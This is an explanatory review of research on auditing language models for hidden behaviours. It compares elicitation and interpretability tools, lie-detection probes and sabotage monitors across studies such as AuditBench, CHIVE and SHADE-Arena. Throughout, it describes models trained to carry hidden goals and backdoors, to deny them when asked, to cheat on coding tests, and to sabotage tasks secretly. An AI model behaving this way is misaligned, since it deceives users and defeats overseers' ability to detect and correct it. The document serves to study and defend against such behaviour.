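Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictitious assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version invents citations when someone asks about AI safety. Another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gives only positive feedback to people who appear to work at Anthropic.

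To instil each behaviour, they trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 synthetic documents that described the assistant as having it. Many of these models confessed when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to. The milder training used only examples of answers that revealed nothing. The stronger training, KTO, also penalised confessions. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of instilling them and two kinds of training against confession give 56 models.

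The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It wrote up to 25,000 tokens of investigation and then made ten guesses. A second model judged whether any guess matched the hidden behaviour. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool configuration, for a total of 896 runs per configuration.

In the simplest configuration, the agent could only chat with the model and set its instructions. Each of the other 12 added one tool:

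- Prefilling forces the model's answer to begin with words the agent chooses. User sampling makes the model write the next message as if it were the user. Text completion makes it continue raw text outside any conversation.
- Scaffolded versions of these three tools use a second model to write 20 or 100 varied prompts and return all the results at once.
- Petri, an automated tester, supplies summaries of 50 conversations it has already held with the model.
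- Five white-box tools use the model's activations. Two of them steer the model by adding a fixed direction to its activations, one to make its answers more honest and the other to imitate the effect of a prefilled confession. The SAE tool lists active features with descriptions. The logit lens translates activations in a middle layer into the words they would predict. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

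| Tool added to chat | Successful runs (%) |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0 |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6 |
| None | 35.5 |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0 |
| Petri summaries | 30.9 |
| Honesty steering | 22.3 |

The averages combine very different results across models. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs on models trained on documents. Given the average, this implies a success rate of only about 31 per cent on models trained on conversations. Raw text resembles the documents that the first group learned from, so the tool may work partly by recovering training data.

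White-box tools helped on one of the four groups, the document-trained models with the milder training against confession. On this group, the five tools averaged 46.9 per cent success, compared with 40.2 per cent for chat alone. Honesty steering scored 11 points below chat, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51 per cent. On conversation-trained models with the milder training, success stayed near 34 per cent with or without white-box tools. On both groups trained with KTO, the tools lowered success by 3 to 4 points on average. No tool of any kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points on the hardest group, the conversation-trained models with KTO.

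Sheshadri and colleagues had tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, and all 12 had received the milder training against confession. This may account for part of the difference in results between the milder training and KTO.

Activation oracles and steering based on confessions were the best white-box tools, while the logit lens and SAEs helped little on any group. SAEs did help in some cases, such as one document-trained model that expressed scepticism towards AI regulation only when a user discussed specific legislation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with SAEs, whose features pointed to AI governance. It did better with activation oracles, which gave 14 successful runs, and with scaffolded prefilling and text completion, which gave 15 each. No white-box tool helped with the model that flattered Anthropic researchers, but scaffolded user sampling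 did, because the model wrote messages from imaginary users who said they worked at Anthropic.

### Good evidence, wrong answer

Some tools produced useful evidence that did not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. When agents used prefilling, they often supplied an opening that the model would probably have written anyway. Scaffolded tools avoid both problems by generating varied inputs automatically, which may be why they did much better than the plain versions of the same techniques.

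Other tools distracted the agent. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent then pursued those false leads. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. In 41 of 64 runs, they found a tendency to defer to users who were wrong, compared with 17 for chat alone. But they found a concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone.

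Agents also failed to turn relevant evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. The SAE tool returned a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Data scientists in an earlier study had similar trouble when they overlooked a suspicious jump in a chart.

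The gap matters for how researchers evaluate tools. To save effort while developing their tools, Sheshadri and colleagues gave a classifier the hidden behaviour and used it to judge whether a tool's outputs pointed to that behaviour. Clues are much easier to recognise when the answer is already known. A tool can therefore pass this test without helping an investigator, just as a heat map can score highly on faithfulness without helping a human user.

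### How the training recipe affects the result

Sheshadri and colleagues varied the training but did not make the models show their behaviours equally often. Szablewski and colleagues did both, using 61 small models with about a billion parameters each. Each model had one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. For each quirk, they adjusted seven training methods to produce it at similar rates.

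The tools' success still varied widely, and the training method that made a quirk easiest to find often differed between tools. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 41.1 per cent of tests on the directly trained models, but in only 16.3 per cent of tests on models that had learned it by imitating another model's outputs. The researchers also used a more realistic method, building the quirk into the original preference training of one base model, and those versions were among the hardest to interpret. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

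Most of the best results also required comparing the model with a copy from before the quirk was added, which auditors of frontier models often don't have. The study used models that are tiny by current standards, but it gives a good reason to distrust any ranking of tools that comes from a single training recipe.

A newer method looks for hidden behaviours by measuring how quickly a model learns them. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a random fraction p of a model's adjustable parameters on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. They then compute

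recovered elicitability = score after training a fraction p / score after training all of them

where the score measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should need less training to show it openly.

The method distinguished the Qwen3-14B versions of seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B. It also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. A large search by other researchers had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B report running code it had not run, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5 per cent of the parameters, recovered elicitability was 0.64 for the invented code runs and 0 for the other two behaviours. The auditor still has to guess the behaviour and write examples of it. Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with others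 in a realistic audit, and they chose the seven models partly because the behaviours showed clearly.

### Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether interpretability tools help explain the natural behaviour of language models. Its system, CHIVE, runs a model on real users' conversations and flags surprising responses. An AI agent then makes various edits to the prompt and measures how often the behaviour recurs.

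In one conversation, Gemma 3 27B explained a function called randomNum, whose parameters were named max and min. Its explanation gave the output range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the true range is 2 to 11. The model misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters a and b, the error occurred in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused it.

The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would substantially change the behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It could also call one of three tools up to five times: an activation oracle, an SAE, or a natural-language autoencoder,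 which describes an activation in prose.

The table gives results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The measure is AUROC, the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
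| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same with a second target model, Qwen3-8B. Allowing more tool calls did not help, and neither did a night of automated attempts to improve the tools' prompts and settings.

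The tools' outputs usually described both the feature that an edit would change and the behaviour in question, but they rarely connected the two. Among 479 true claims, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link for three (0.6 per cent). Weaker clues appeared for 47 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could infer from the conversation.

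The tools did change the predictor's answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, it more often predicted that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on false ones. In one case, Gemma copied the name of a streaming channel, "xqc", from an unrelated default setting in the prompt. The tool's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly treated the default setting as irrelevant.

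These results seem to conflict with earlier auditing games, in which the same kinds of tools helped. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier games' use of planted behaviours. Narrow training leaves traces in a model's activations that are unrelated to the current prompt. If a model is hiding a secret word, for example, an investigator can look for a concept that is active although nobody has mentioned it. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, such as a parameter name, so nothing in the activations seems unusual.

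This explanation fits the cases it describes, but the conflict is smaller than Karvonen and colleagues suggest. They say the tools clearly helped in earlier games, including AuditBench, but SAEs helped little overall there, and white-box tools as a group helped on only one of the four kinds of model.

Defenders of these tools often say they are better at suggesting hypotheses than at testing them. Karvonen and colleagues checked this with four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a behaviour. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models. The models named the cause within their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts, so the hypotheses were fairly easy to reach without the tool.

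CHIVE's designers acknowledge that anyone who can run the model can test an edit directly, so nobody needs a tool to predict the result. The task stands in for harder questions that no edit can settle, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested affected an answer. Failure at the task suggests, but does not prove, that the tools would also fail on those questions.

### Lie detectors

Researchers who study deception usually define a lie as a statement that contradicts what a model believes. Most detectors of such lies are probes, simple classifiers trained on the model's activations. A linear probe computes the score w · h + b, where h is the vector of activations and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A high score indicates a lie.

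Early results were promising. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to distinguish deceptive from honest arguments. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters. They were 70 to 80 per cent accurate on models with more than 7 billion, and over 90 per cent accurate on versions of these models trained to reason. Between 20 and nearly 100 directions in a model's activations carried information about deception.

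If deception takes many forms inside a model, one probe may miss some. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that their best universal probe raised AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. The larger gain requires knowing the type of deception in advance. The pair of instructions used to create the honest and deceptive training examples explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in the probes' performance.

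In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) re-examined a well-known 2025 probe from Apollo Research, which reportedly caught at least 96 per cent of lies with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. They found an error in the code that set the probe's threshold. With the error corrected, the probe caught 73.2 per cent of lies. They also cite Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of tests on which this probe and another kind of detector performed near chance in many settings.

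Cooney and colleagues argue that many earlier tests could not reliably establish whether a model was lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still represents the sky as blue, and training may have changed that too. They therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning revealed a belief that their answers contradicted. One had learned that its user was a woman. It wrote this in its reasoning and used feminine endings when translating into French, but when asked, it denied knowing the user's gender.

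The table compares three detectors on ordinary models instructed to lie and on these specially trained models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared.

| Detector | Accuracy, instructed lies | Accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
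| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Did-You-Lie probe reads the model's activations as it answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. The unrelated-questions detector uses the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" in reply to 50 irrelevant questions. Both of these and the Apollo probe did much worse on trained lies. The Apollo probe still ranked many lies above honest answers (AUROC 0.75), but its threshold no longer separated them. A language model that read the written reasoning reached an accuracy of 0.82, but the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief, which favoured this detector.

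Larger probes trained on more data have since done better. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 conversations labelled by whether the last answer contained a falsehood that the earlier text exposed. Their most flexible probe combines activations from several layers and many words. They tested the probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five models, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with beliefs about the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that deliberately did badly at maths. This rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the behaviour.

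A much simpler detector did just as well on these models. It prompts the model with a question about whether its answer was truthful and compares the probabilities of the two possible replies. Its median AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the flexible probe. The high scores on hidden goals are therefore weak evidence that reading activations adds anything.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the eighth model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. The probe detected these denials almost perfectly. The model behaved normally when the instructions identified the user as being on the free tier. In that setting the probe detected only 2 per cent of its denials, at a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, so an auditor who tested only the free tier would have had no warning.

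The evidence is stronger for monitoring agents as they work. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which agents secretly pursue a harmful task alongside their assigned one, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent on the largest Qwen model, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than a monitor based on Kimi K3 did. Monitors based on some leading commercial models did worse, partly because their providers blocked many requests. The probes were also far cheaper to run.

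The six axioms can't be used to judge whether a probe detects lies, because a probe gives each answer one score and doesn't score individual features. They would apply if an auditor asked how much each activation contributed to the probe's score. For a linear probe, she could use either IG or the Shapley value, since both give the same result on linear models with the same baseline.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

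SAEs could improve lie detection if their features separated deception from other concepts more cleanly than raw activations do. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared the two in Gemma 2 27B. SAE features generally did as well as raw activations or slightly worse. The main exception was a set of conversations in which the model was under pressure to give harmful information, where SAE features improved some probes.

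*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) compared SAE features with linear probes for detecting whether a model represents a question as answerable. On familiar data, the best SAE features were about 80 per cent accurate and the linear probes about 90 per cent. Results varied widely on new datasets. A few SAE features matched the linear probe on one new dataset, but an auditor would have needed the new data to know which features to trust.

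Unlike probes, however, SAEs don't need labelled examples of the behaviour, which makes them more attractive when the auditor doesn't know what to look for, as in the 2025 game and the AuditBench case about AI regulation. Even in the AuditBench case, other tools found the scepticism about regulation more often than SAEs did.

### Audits that use feature attributions

None of AuditBench's 13 tool configurations or CHIVE's three tools is a feature attribution method justified by axioms. They produce new conversations, lists of predicted words, or descriptions of activations. The six axioms cannot rank such outputs, so these success rates cannot be correlated with the axioms. The researchers chose tools that had worked in earlier audits or seemed promising, and judged them by uplift.

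Attribution methods are absent partly because they explain an output the auditor already has, while on AuditBench the hard part is often finding a revealing output. CHIVE looks like a better fit, because the cause of the behaviour is usually in the prompt. High scores for the words "max" and "min" would have pointed to the cause of Gemma's error. But CHIVE allows only tools that read the model's activations without intervening. SHAP and IG run the model on altered inputs, so they would probably break this rule.

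A few recent studies do apply attributions to related questions. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) used IG to find which words made two Phi-3 models classify a prompt as a test instead of real use. It attributed the difference between the scores for "Evaluation" and "Deployment" to the words in the prompt, using 50 steps from the baseline. It then set the contributions of the surrounding instructions to zero, so the published attributions can violate completeness even though IG satisfies it.

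*LLM Forensics* (2026) looked for the SAE features behind a backdoor that made a model switch to French. It used gradient times activation, a form of gradient times input, to estimate the effect of removing each feature. In late layers, a feature could score highly because it helped produce the French text, even though changing it did not control the backdoor. The study therefore treated the scores as supporting evidence and also tested the effect of removing or amplifying features.

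*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) comes closest to an audit with SHAP. The models in this study return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing any text, which makes SHAP practical. An explanation based on 512 combinations of words takes 1.3 to 3.2 seconds on the faster models, but would take 4 to 41 minutes with a model that writes out its answer.

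Delaunay planted rules in 86 prompts. Under each rule, the model had to classify a routine medical note as an emergency if the note contained certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". Some rules required two words together, and others required any one of several.

Rules of the second kind are difficult for leave-one-out, which deletes one word at a time. Suppose the probability of "emergency" is 0.989 with two code words, 0.943 with either one alone and 0.01 with neither. Deleting one word lowers the probability by only 0.046, so both words look unimportant. The Shapley value also counts what a word adds when the other is absent, and gives each word about 0.49. The Banzhaf value gives the same scores here even though it violates completeness in general, so completeness does not explain the difference.

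Delaunay mainly compared two versions of Kernel SHAP. The usual version explained the probability, and the other its log-odds, which keep changing when the probability is already close to 1. On the rules that any one of several words could satisfy, the usual version recovered the relationship between the words in 57.1 to 82.1 per cent of cases, and the log-odds version in 89.3 to 100 per cent. On rules that required both words, the two versions performed about equally well. Each version satisfies completeness for the output it explains, so the axioms cannot account for the difference. It came from the choice of output, which the uniqueness theorems leave to the user.

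The log-odds version also scored better on faithfulness, but the metric measured changes in log-odds, which gave that version an advantage. Each rule also appeared in the prompt, along with the words that triggered it, whereas the auditor of a model with a hidden behaviour would first have to find an input that triggers the behaviour.
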